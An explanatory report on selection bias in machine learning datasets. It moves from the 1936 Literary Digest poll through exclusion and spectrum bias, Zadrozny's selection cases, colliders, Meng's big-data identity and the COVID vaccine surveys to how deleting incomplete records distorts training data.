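# Selection bias in datasets: how excluded records and unrepresentative samples distort machine learning

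## What selection bias in a dataset is, and its two forms

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when a record's inclusion in a dataset depends on features or outcomes relevant to the question being studied. Statisticians were writing about it in the 1930s in connection with opinion polls. It matters for machine learning because a model learns from examples and cannot learn from cases missing from its training data. For instance, a model that learns to recognise a disease from hospital patients may be wrong about people who have the disease but have never been to a hospital.

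### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

The best-known case is the 1936 election forecast by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine whose postal polls had picked the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. For the 1936 race between the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, and his Republican challenger, Alf Landon, the magazine mailed about 10 million postcard ballots. It took most of the names from telephone directories and registers of car owners, and others from club rosters, voter rolls, occupational records and city directories (Lusinchi, 2012, *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*). Nearly 2.4 million people, about 24 percent, sent their cards back.

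On 31 October the magazine printed its final count: 1,293,669 for Landon and 972,897 for Roosevelt. The article, which the website History Matters reproduces, assured readers that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They pointed to 54 percent for Landon and 41 percent for Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61 percent. (Some accounts put the forecast for Landon at 57 percent. That figure leaves out the minor candidates, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer explain in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*.)

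The target population is all the cases a forecast or model has to be right about, in this case the 45.6 million people who voted that November. The sampling frame is the list or source that cases can come from, here the magazine's mailing list. The sample is the set of cases the collector ends up with, here the returned cards. A voter could be missing from the sample because the magazine didn't have their address or because they didn't reply.

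Selection bias differs from random sampling error, which is the chance difference between even a fair sample and its population. Random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. A random sample of 1,000 voters would usually have come within 3 percentage points of Roosevelt's true share, and one as large as the *Digest*'s would usually have come within 0.07 of a point. The magazine's error, counting only votes for the two main candidates, was 19.6 points. More cards of the same kind would not have helped. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) stress in *A survey on bias in machine learning research* that a larger sample does not reduce bias.

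The direction of the errors also reveals selection bias. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth, but Chance and colleagues found that the 1936 poll overstated the Republican share in every state, as the 1928 poll had. The Republican candidate won easily in 1928, so the magazine still named the right winner despite the error, and its run of correct predictions was poor evidence that its method was sound.

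Lusinchi found that 53.9 percent of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt, and that only those who owned both leaned towards Landon. The figures come from a Gallup poll of May 1937, which asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Lusinchi weighted the answers to match the election result and the known rates of ownership. The finding conflicts with the usual textbook explanation, which attributes the *Digest*'s error to its mailing list on the grounds that people with telephones and cars were better off than most during the Depression and voted Republican. Data scientists still repeat a version of this explanation. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (Ho and Beyan, 2020), for example, cites the *Digest* poll as one that over-represented the rich.

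The same Gallup poll makes it possible to estimate roughly how much of the error came from the mailing list and how much from people not replying. Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 62.5 percent nationally, an estimated 56.6 percent among everyone on the mailing list, and 42.9 percent on the returned cards. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error and the failure to reply for 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

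These numbers are uncertain because they rest on what 764 people remembered months later, in a poll whose interviewers filled quotas instead of choosing people at random. Lusinchi also had to assume that the correction for people who replied suited people who did not. An earlier rough calculation by the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the missing replies, but in both analyses the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone on its list had answered. The editors' own post-mortem is consistent with this. They had written to between a third and all of the registered voters in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, and they got the same result there as in the rest of the country.

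In machine learning, developers fit a model to one part of the sample, the training set, and test it on a part they held back, the test set. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, warn that the population a model is used on may not resemble the one it was developed on. A test set drawn from the same sample as the training set will not reveal the difference. If the *Digest* had set aside a random fifth of its returned cards for testing, a forecast from the other four fifths would have matched those cards to within about 0.2 of a percentage point but missed the election result by almost 20 points.

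### Exclusion bias and spectrum bias

Exclusion bias arises when cleaning rules, search filters or time limits remove cases from a dataset or keep them out. Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom died, and an analyst deletes every record without a blood test. Some patients died before anyone could draw blood, so the rule removes 40 of the 100 who died but only 60 of the 900 who lived. The remaining 900 records include 60 deaths, which gives a death rate of 6.7 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

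Deleting records does not necessarily bias a dataset. If the analyst had removed 100 records at random, the expected death rate would have stayed at 10 percent, though the estimate would have been less precise. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) makes the same point about clinical studies, whose strict criteria for admitting patients add no bias as long as the patients in the study still represent the target population.

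Spectrum bias occurs when the range or mix of cases in a dataset differs from that of the target population. *Fast Causal Inference with Non-Random Missingness by Test-Wise Deletion* (2017) introduces selection bias with the example of a psychologist who wants to discover principles of the mind that apply to people in general but has data only from college students. The range of this sample is too narrow, and testing more students would not widen it.

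A sample can also cover the whole range in the wrong proportions. Open Litter Map is a collection of litter photographs that volunteers take and upload. Its website and app were at first only in English, and most of the volunteers lived in the United Kingdom. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski observe that someone who did not know this might conclude from the data that the United Kingdom has more litter than India.

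Many datasets have both forms of selection bias. Suppose the psychologist gives 200 students a memory test, and 20 of them find it so hard that they give up. The psychologist discards their files and reports an average score of 80 for the other 180. Had the 20 finished, they would have averaged 50, and the average for all 200 students would have been 77. Adults in general would have averaged 70. The reported average is therefore 10 points too high for adults, of which 3 points come from discarding the files and 7 from testing only students.

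The main reason to distinguish the two parts of that error is that they need different fixes. The psychologist can go back to the 20 files, or at least count them and ask why those students stopped. There are no such files for older adults, so the only remedies are to recruit some or to find other information about how older people do on such tests.

### Other names and other divisions

The division into exclusion and spectrum bias is a working one, and the field has no settled taxonomy, so the same error can be classified differently. The *Digest* poll counted the cards that came back without discarding any, so by the definitions above its error was spectrum bias, a wrong mix of voters. Google's online machine learning course divides selection bias into coverage bias, non-response bias and sampling bias, and the poll's error would fall under two of these.

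The course illustrates all three with a company that wants to predict sales of a new product from surveys. If the company telephones people who bought its own product but not people who bought a rival's, the data have coverage bias. If it telephones both groups but the rival's customers are 80 percent more likely to refuse, the data have non-response bias. If it takes the first 200 people who answer an email instead of choosing at random, the data have sampling bias. These categories follow the steps of a survey and work well for one, but a record that someone collected properly and later deleted doesn't clearly fit any of them.

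"Exclusion bias" is used especially inconsistently. Ho and Beyan place it in the cleaning stage and use it both for losing an important chunk of data and for keeping outliers that should have been removed. In their example, a customer file has an average income of 0.8 million dollars and two customers far out of line with the rest, and keeping those two counts as exclusion bias. It does not count under the definition used here, since no case is missing. Medical authors stay closer to the ordinary meaning of "exclusion". In *Statistics decrypted*, a review of statistical practice, exclusion bias means that a study is more likely to leave out a certain population, such as pregnant women. *Early weight bearing in tibial plateau fractures treated with ORIF*, a review of studies on a knee injury, treats "attrition or exclusion bias" as a single item, covering systematic differences in which participants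 drop out of the analysis.

Epidemiologists use the term "exclusion bias" more narrowly still. In a case-control study, they compare the past exposures of people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls). Exclusion bias arises when researchers apply an exclusion to the controls but not to the cases. In 1974, three studies reported that users of reserpine, a drug for high blood pressure, had three to four times the usual risk of breast cancer. Nine later studies contradicted them. Researchers at Yale University eventually attributed the discrepancy to the original studies' rejection of people with cardiovascular disease as controls. These people are the most likely to take a blood pressure drug, so rejecting them made reserpine use look rare among women without cancer and, by comparison, common among women with it.

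The term "spectrum bias" comes from research on medical diagnostic tests. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021) defines it as studying a test in a different range of people from those the test is meant for, which can change the share of true cases it catches and the share of healthy people it clears. The paper also extends the term to face recognition systems that are less accurate on Black people because white faces dominate the data. This report uses the wider sense.

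Researchers define selection bias in two ways. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a guide for researchers who search large genetic databases for links to disease, defines it as a sample's failure to represent the target population. The guide explicitly sets aside the definitions used in research on treatment effects, which belong to a second tradition concerned with cause and effect. The standard statement of that tradition is *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), in which the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues trace many differently named biases to selection on a common effect of two variables, one tied to the exposure and the other to the outcome. Lists of the types of selection bias vary too. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) reports a list of five, including volunteer bias and loss to follow-up,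 and a second framework based on structural mechanisms.

The first tradition usually fits a predictive model better, since the question is whether the model will predict accurately for the people it serves. The second still matters because selection can create a pattern in the data that does not exist in the population, and a model will learn that pattern like any other.

### Problems that resemble selection bias

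A model can serve a small group badly even when its training sample is random, because the sample contains few of the group's members. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 50 of its members. The sample matches the population, so it has no selection bias in the statistical sense, but any rate estimated from those 50 people has a margin of error more than four times as wide as the same rate estimated from the other 950. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias, and they also use the term when faulty sampling makes a group too small in the data.

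When a group is too small to give precise figures, the solution may be to deliberately collect many more of its members than its share of the population would call for. The US National Center for Health Statistics does this in many of its surveys. It oversamples minority populations to get precise figures for them, then gives each person a weight that restores the true proportions in the totals. An unbalanced sample does little harm when the collector knows exactly how unbalanced it is, but the *Digest*'s editors did not know this about their sample and did not try to find out.

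Selection bias differs from labelling error, in which the right cases are present but labelled wrongly. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and improves it by collecting more photographs of women. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates, and finds that collecting more data on women doesn't help. The second model learned from human assessors' ratings, and more ratings from the same assessors only repeat their judgement.

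Some data are hard to classify this way. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski treat predicting crime from arrest records as a sampling problem, because offenders the police never caught are missing. Suresh and Guttag treat it as a measurement problem, because arrest is used as a proxy for committing a crime. Either classification can be right, depending on the dataset. Cases are missing if it contains only people who were arrested, but the labels are wrong if it contains everyone and marks uncaught offenders as innocent.

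Researchers who study language models also use "selection bias" to mean a model's tendency to favour an answer to a multiple-choice question because of its letter or position. This is unrelated to which cases enter a dataset. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traced the tendency mainly to a built-in preference for certain option letters. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) measured it in 41 versions of openly available models by rotating the options and counting how often the chosen answer changed.

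## How selection changes what a model learns

A model trained on selected data may or may not learn the pattern of the target population, depending on why cases entered the dataset. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) set out a notation for determining whether it does, and later researchers have kept that notation.

Each case has inputs x, such as a patient's age and test results, and an outcome y, which the model has to predict. Zadrozny adds a selection indicator s, which is 1 if the case enters the dataset and 0 otherwise. The target population contains both kinds of case, but the developer has only those with s = 1.

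### The selection equation

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a case drawn at random from the target population has inputs x and outcome y, and let P(x, y | s = 1) be the same probability among selected cases. The chance of drawing a case that has x and y and is also in the dataset can be written in two ways, which must be equal:

P(x, y | s = 1) × P(s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) × P(x, y)

Dividing both sides by P(s = 1), the share of all cases that enter the dataset, gives the selection equation:

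P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) × P(x, y) / P(s = 1)

If a kind of case is twice as likely as average to be selected, it will be twice as common in the data as in the population, and a kind that has no chance of being selected will be missing from the data.

Most predictive models estimate P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Applying the same reasoning to cases that share the same inputs gives

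P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x)

The last fraction is the distortion. It equals 1 when, among cases with the same inputs, the outcome does not affect the chance of selection. The selected data then show the true relation between inputs and outcome. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), a neuroscience paper, reports a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, the selected data alone are enough to recover P(y | x) if and only if this condition holds.

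### Zadrozny's four cases

Zadrozny distinguishes four cases by what selection depends on. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have a heart attack within a year.

| Selection depends on | Example | Missing-data term | Effect on P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The hospital draws patients by lottery | Missing completely at random | None |
| Inputs only | It follows up older patients more often, and age is an input | Missing at random | None, where cases have a chance of selection |
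| Outcome only | It keeps every patient who had a heart attack and a fifth of the others | Missing not at random | Multiplies the odds by a constant |
| Inputs and outcome | Older patients, and patients who had a heart attack, are likelier to come back | Missing not at random | Can distort it in any direction |

The terms in the third column come from statistical work on missing data. Values are missing at random if the chance that they are missing depends only on measured values, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves, as *Fast Causal Inference with Non-Random Missingness by Test-Wise Deletion* explains. In selection, the missing value is the outcome of an unselected record. Zadrozny matches the terms to three of the four cases and describes selection on the outcome simply as a change in the base rate, the share of records that have the outcome. By the usual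 definition, this case is also missing not at random, because selection depends on the unrecorded outcome.

The match is imperfect because "missing at random" assumes that the analyst can still see the inputs of cases without outcomes, whereas a hospital has neither inputs nor outcomes for people who never came in. In many datasets, some cases are missing entirely and others are recorded with blanks.

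Zadrozny considers selection on inputs the most important case for people who build classifiers, because it is more realistic than assuming a random sample and still allows a model to learn the right relation. This case applies only if the model's inputs include everything that affects selection. For example, a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment learns from patients whose doctors chose to treat them. Its inputs must include whatever the doctors took into account, even facts that do not directly influence side effects. Researchers cannot check this from the selected data alone, because they would also need outcomes for the patients who were not selected.

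### When selection on inputs is harmless

Selection on inputs, which statisticians call covariates, produces covariate shift. The sample and the target population have different distributions of inputs but the same relation between inputs and outcome. For example, if a hospital's records overrepresent old people, the average risk of a heart attack in the records is too high. The risk at each age can still be right, and a model that uses age can learn it.

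It can do so only where there is overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of entering the sample. If the records contain nobody under 40, a prediction for a 25-year-old extends a pattern found in older people, and there is no way to tell from the data whether that pattern holds at 25. Thin overlap is a milder problem. Estimates are less precise for kinds of case that rarely enter the sample, but Zadrozny shows that these estimates approach the right values as the sample grows if the method estimates P(y | x) directly.

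The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true relation. Statisticians call such a model well specified. In a classic 2000 result, Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed that selection on inputs does matter for a misspecified model. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates misspecification with a model that can only fit straight lines when the true relation is a quadratic curve.

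Suppose an input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often in the target population, and the outcome is always its square, so it is 0, 1 or 4. The best-fitting straight line for the population predicts 3.67 for an input of 2, which is fairly close to 4. Now suppose that only 1 percent of the sample has an input of 2, and the rest divides evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line for the sample predicts 2.18 for an input of 2, and its mean squared error in the target population is about five times as large. More data sampled the same way would not help, because no straight line passes through all three points, and fitting leaves the largest error where the sample has the fewest cases. A model that could fit a curve would learn to predict 4 for an input of 2 from either dataset.

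Zadrozny tested four methods on US census records. People under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, but Zadrozny left the test data unchanged. With logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, the gap between models built on selected and random samples narrowed as the samples grew. With a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes, the gap did not narrow. With naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated to each other once the outcome is known, the error rate rose as the selected sample grew. Decision trees did well, which surprised Zadrozny because the analysis had suggested that they would do badly.

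Zadrozny explains the first result by arguing that logistic regression estimates P(y | x) directly, so selection on inputs does not affect it. This is true only if the real relation between x and y has the shape that logistic regression assumes. Otherwise, logistic regression has the same problem as the straight line.

When the model is well specified, no method does much better than ignoring the selection. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove this for a broad class of models. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model, chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Applied to the selected data without any adjustment, it has an error on the target population, beyond what is unavoidable, that shrinks roughly in proportion to

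Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of selected cases, and the matrices I_T and I_S measure how much information a typical case carries about the parameters, I_T for the target population and I_S for the sample. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Without selection the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of parameters. The trace grows when predictions for the target population depend on parameters about which the selected cases carry little information. Selection then has the same effect as a smaller sample, and more data helps. For a misspecified model the result does not hold, and importance weighting, which makes under-represented cases count for more, can do better.

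Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that flexibility brings a model closer to this harmless case, but show that flexible models can still be misspecified, for instance when a method that fits smooth curves is applied to a relation with a sudden jump. When the model is misspecified, the method they analysed converges on the best fit for the sample, which may not be the best fit for the target population.

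A flexible model also cannot make up for a lack of overlap between selected and excluded patients. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* tested models on synthetic and partly synthetic patient data, focusing on selection that depends only on inputs. The models' performance still differed substantially between patients who resembled those selected and patients who resembled those left out. The theory that such selection is harmless assumes large samples and adequate models, and a clinical dataset may meet neither condition.

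### Selection on the outcome

Developers often select on the outcome deliberately. If a disease is rare, they may keep the records of every patient who has it and discard most of the rest, which saves computing time and leaves the two groups closer in size.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a base rate of 10 percent. For the training sample, a developer keeps all 100 and a random 20 percent of the other 900, or 180 people. In the sample, 100 of 280 patients have the disease, or 35.7 percent, and a model fitted to it will overstate the risk.

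The correction is simple with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The odds of disease in the sample are 100 to 180, or 0.556. Multiplying by 0.2, the share of healthy patients that the developer kept, gives odds of 0.111, or 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent.

The same multiplication corrects each patient's prediction. Selection on the outcome multiplies everyone's odds by P(s = 1 | y = 1) / P(s = 1 | y = 0), here 1/0.2 = 5. If the model gives a patient a 50 percent risk, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 0.2 gives a corrected risk of 16.7 percent. The ranking of patients by risk does not change, because the factor is the same for everyone. The uncorrected model could still pick out the 50 patients most in need of a scan, but its inflated risks would be a poor basis for deciding whether to treat any one of them. To correct the model,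 the developer has to know either the 20 percent selection rate for y = 0 or the true base rate, from which that rate can be calculated.

Case-control studies depend on the same arithmetic. They report an odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among people exposed to something divided by the odds among people who were not. Over-sampling the sick multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Smith and VanderWeele (2019) point out in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* that researchers can therefore ignore the higher probability of selecting cases than controls. The bias did not cancel in the reserpine studies of 1974, because their rule for rejecting controls made selection depend on both the outcome and something closely tied to taking the drug.

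### Selection on both, and colliders

When selection depends on inputs and outcome together, the factor may not cancel. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives a formula for a yes-or-no exposure and a yes-or-no outcome. The odds ratio in the selected data equals the true odds ratio multiplied by

(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

where p10, for example, is the chance of selection for someone who has the exposure but not the outcome. The factor is 1 if selection depends on the exposure alone or on the outcome alone. If it depends on both, the factor is 1 only when the two influences happen to multiply exactly.

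Selection can make independent traits correlated. Suppose traits A and B are independent and each has probability one half. The four combinations (both traits, A only, B only and neither) each make up a quarter of the population. If a sample includes only cases with at least one trait, the three remaining combinations each make up a third of it. Every sampled case that lacks A has B, but only half of those with A have B. The correlation between A and B is −0.5 in the sample, compared with 0 in the population. The odds ratio falls from 1 to 0 because the sample contains no cases with neither trait.

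Selection here is a collider, a variable influenced by two others. It is called a collider because the arrows from A and B meet at s in a causal diagram. Selecting on a collider can create an association between its causes, because if one cause is absent in a selected case, the other is more likely to explain why that case is in the data.

Smith and VanderWeele discuss a possible medical example, the "obesity paradox", in which obesity appears to protect people who have a disease such as heart failure. Obesity is one cause of heart failure, so patients who are not obese must have developed it from some other cause. If that cause is more dangerous than obesity, the obese patients will live longer on average even though obesity does not protect them. Genetic studies restricted to people with one disease have the same problem. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*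 explains that factors that independently raise the risk of the disease become associated among the patients.

Road safety researchers face selection bias when they compare drivers who were responsible for a crash with drivers who were not. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) shows that the data do not give the true odds ratio when both the exposure and the outcome affect which drivers are included. If drunk drivers have more severe crashes, for example, and only severe crashes are recorded, a comparison of the recorded drivers may misestimate the danger of drunk driving.

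A model trained only on cases with at least one of two traits, A and B, will predict B with certainty for every case without A. In the whole population, half of the cases without A also lack B, so the model will be wrong about them. It would be right if it were used only on cases with at least one trait, where the pattern holds. Selecting on a collider therefore harms a predictive model only if the model is used on cases that were not selected in the same way as its training data.

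According to Zadrozny, when selection depends on both the inputs and the outcome, a model cannot learn the true relation between them from the selected cases unless the developer has further variables that fully account for selection and are recorded for every case, selected or not.

### Why a larger sample does not help

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for errors like that of the *Literary Digest* poll, which was wrong despite millions of replies. Suppose n cases from a population of N enter the dataset, so the sampled fraction f is n/N. Each case has an outcome y and a selection indicator s.

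Because s is 0 for every case outside the sample, the sample average of y equals the population average of s × y divided by the population average of s, which is f. The error of the sample average is therefore

average(s × y) / f − average(y) = [average(s × y) − average(s) × average(y)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of s and y. A covariance equals the correlation, written ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of y is σ, and that of s, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

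error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is thus the product of three things: how strongly inclusion is tied to the outcome, how small a part of the population the sample covers, and how much the outcome varies. The identity follows from algebra and assumes only that the recorded values are correct. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that it holds for both random and non-random samples.

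To see what a selected sample is worth, compare it with a random one. The mean squared error of an average from m random draws is about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for m gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.005 and a sampled fraction of 1 percent, m is 404. Any such sample estimates an average about as accurately as 400 random draws would, whether it contains ten thousand cases or ten million.

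The correlation of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where it measures how reluctant Donald Trump's supporters were to report their choice. Meng then imagines polls that together reach 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95 percent of supporters respond compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else, the correlation between responding and supporting the candidate is −0.005. Measured support would be 47.5 percent, an error of 2.5 points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400.

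When only 1 percent of people respond, even a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 percentage points in response rates, which means that one side is about 10 percent less likely to respond than the other. A gap a tenth as large would still make the 2.3 million responses only as informative as 40,000 random ones.

In a simple random sample, ρ is about 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows. That is why 1,000 random voters are about as informative in a large country as in a small one. If people choose whether to respond, ρ doesn't have to shrink this way. The error then grows in proportion to √N relative to the error of a random sample of the same size, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

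Meng warns that larger datasets make us more confident in wrong estimates, because the usual margin of error depends only on the sample size, n. For 2.3 million responses, that margin is about 0.07 points, while the actual error in the example is 2.5 points.

Size does help once the dataset covers most of the population, since the error falls to zero as f approaches 1. Meng asks whether to trust a survey of 1 percent of the population with a 60 percent response rate, or an administrative dataset that covers 80 percent of the population without random sampling. The administrative dataset is more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If it covered only half the population, the threshold would be about 13 times. Researchers can't estimate ρ from the dataset alone, because every case in it has s = 1. They need the true average from an outside source.

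### The US vaccine surveys

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical size | Where respondents came from | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
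|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the truth. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result in India, where the international version of the survey had a median of 25,000 responses a week but was only as accurate as a random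 sample of about 2 people. A smaller Indian survey, with a median of 2,700 responses, was as accurate as a random sample of about 9.

The American surveys overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered them. People with less education were less likely to be vaccinated, and after weighting, only 21 percent of the Facebook sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. The Facebook survey's weights did not adjust for education or race. The Household Pulse adjusted for both but was still more than ten points too high in late May, so education and race cannot fully explain the error. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in a rural area also mattered.

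They also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, the variables the Facebook survey relied on. The result was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time, which suggests that recruitment made more difference than weighting. The Ipsos panel gives tablets and internet access to members who have none at home.

The CDC's figures were imperfect because states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5 or 10 percent, and the surveys stayed in the same order. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked, two missed the CDC figure.

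The designers of the Facebook survey replied in Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. An overestimate that is the same in every state does not affect the ranking of the states. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's accuracy in ranking the states by vaccination rate on 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer.

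This is a fair objection to judging the whole survey by the figure "fewer than 10", since a sample of ten people could not rank fifty states. But some comparisons are still unreliable. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias changed over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani add that some respondents may have answered wrongly, in which case the calculated ρ does not measure selection alone. Bradley and colleagues accept this and treat ρ as an index of total error.

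### From averages to predictions

Meng's identity applies to the average of any quantity that has a value for each case, including a finished model's error. It therefore describes how far the model's average error on a selected test set can be from its average error in the target population. It does not describe training, where the data determine the model itself. Meng left individual predictions to a later paper and called extending the identity beyond averages an open problem.

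Selection bias can distort a model's predictions much less than it distorts an average. Suppose half of a population is young, with a vaccination rate of 40 percent, and half is old, with a rate of 80 percent. The true average is 60 percent, but a sample in which 90 percent of people are old gives an average of 76 percent. A model that uses age can still learn the correct rate for each group from this sample, provided that selection depends only on age.

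Selection can also harm a predictor much more than it harms an estimated average. If we select only cases that have both or neither of the two independent traits from the earlier example, half of the selected cases have B, exactly as in the population. Selection is therefore uncorrelated with B, and the error in Meng's identity is zero. But A predicts B perfectly in the sample, and a model that learned this would do no better than chance in the population.

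More training data can therefore help or hurt, depending on where it comes from. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used a database of 208 American hospitals to study models that predict deaths in intensive care. In one example, a hospital that had used up its own records could add data from any of 11 others, but the effect of each on accuracy at the original hospital was uncertain. Extra records make the model's estimates more precise, but they also make the training data less representative of the patients the model will serve. In the experiments, adding a source sometimes lowered overall accuracy and sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients.

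Developers of some systems may be unable to tell from their data how much damage selection has done. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) examines data collected passively from social systems, such as film ratings. A few popular films receive most of the ratings, and most pairs of viewer and film have none. Many different patterns of taste fit the recorded ratings equally well but imply different values for the missing ones. Nickel proves that, without strong assumptions about taste, no error estimate computed from such data is reliable for the vast majority of pairs, even if it uses weights to correct for selection.

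Collecting more ratings in the same way is a very inefficient remedy, because most new ratings go to films that already have plenty. Nickel's result applies to a recommender that has to be right about every viewer and every film equally. A service that only needs to be right about the films people are likely to watch has an easier task, because those are the films it has data on.

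## How data cleaning removes cases

Data cleaning means finding faulty records and repairing or deleting them before training a model. *CleanML* (2019), a study of how cleaning affects classifiers, covers five common kinds of fault: missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistencies and wrong labels. A cleaning rule that deletes records is a selection rule like those in the previous section. Its harm depends on which cases it deletes and whether their outcomes differ from the rest.

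### Deleting incomplete records

Complete-case analysis, or listwise deletion, keeps only the records that have a value in every column the analysis uses. Many statistical packages do this by default. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025) cites a survey across disciplines in which 81 percent of studies used complete-case analysis.

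Records are rarely incomplete purely by chance. People skip questions when they think the answer may count against them, and patients who seldom see a doctor have few test results. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) compared groups by sex, race or age in datasets that fairness researchers often use. In four of six comparisons, the historically disadvantaged group had more incomplete records.

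Suppose a dataset has 800 records from group A, 5 percent of them incomplete, and 200 from group B, 40 percent of them incomplete. Complete-case analysis deletes 40 records from A and 80 from B. B's share of the data falls from 20 percent to 13.6 percent (120 of the remaining 880 records).

The smaller share alone would make estimates for B less precise, but not wrong on average. But suppose 60 of B's 200 members are positive, meaning they have the outcome the model has to predict, and 48 of those 60 are among the 80 incomplete records. Deleting the incomplete records leaves 12 positive members out of 120, so B's positive rate falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. If A's true rate is also 30 percent and its incomplete records are typical, members of A will wrongly appear three times as likely to be positive as members of B in the cleaned data.

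When selection depends only on the outcome, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the factor varies with the inputs, a logistic regression also misestimates the effects of those inputs. In the example, the factor is 1 for group A but 0.26 for group B, because the deletion keeps 20 percent of B's positive cases and 77 percent of its negative cases. The model will wrongly learn that belonging to B lowers the risk. If group membership is not an input, the model can make the same error through inputs correlated with it, such as postcode.

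If incompleteness depends only on inputs that the model uses, deletion is as harmless as any other selection on inputs.

Deleting incomplete rows tends to remove more data from a wide table, because one missing value in any column is enough to discard a row. Chen and Cummings (2025), in *To impute or not to impute*, asked 70 machine learning researchers and engineers about a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns, with ten of the columns each missing 10 percent of their values. About 21 percent of the participants would delete the incomplete rows, which would leave only about 3,490 rows if the values were missing independently. When thirty columns were each missing 30 percent of their values, 6 percent would still delete the incomplete rows, though under the same assumption the table would probably have no complete rows. In real data, missing values tend to cluster in the same rows, so the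 loss is usually smaller.

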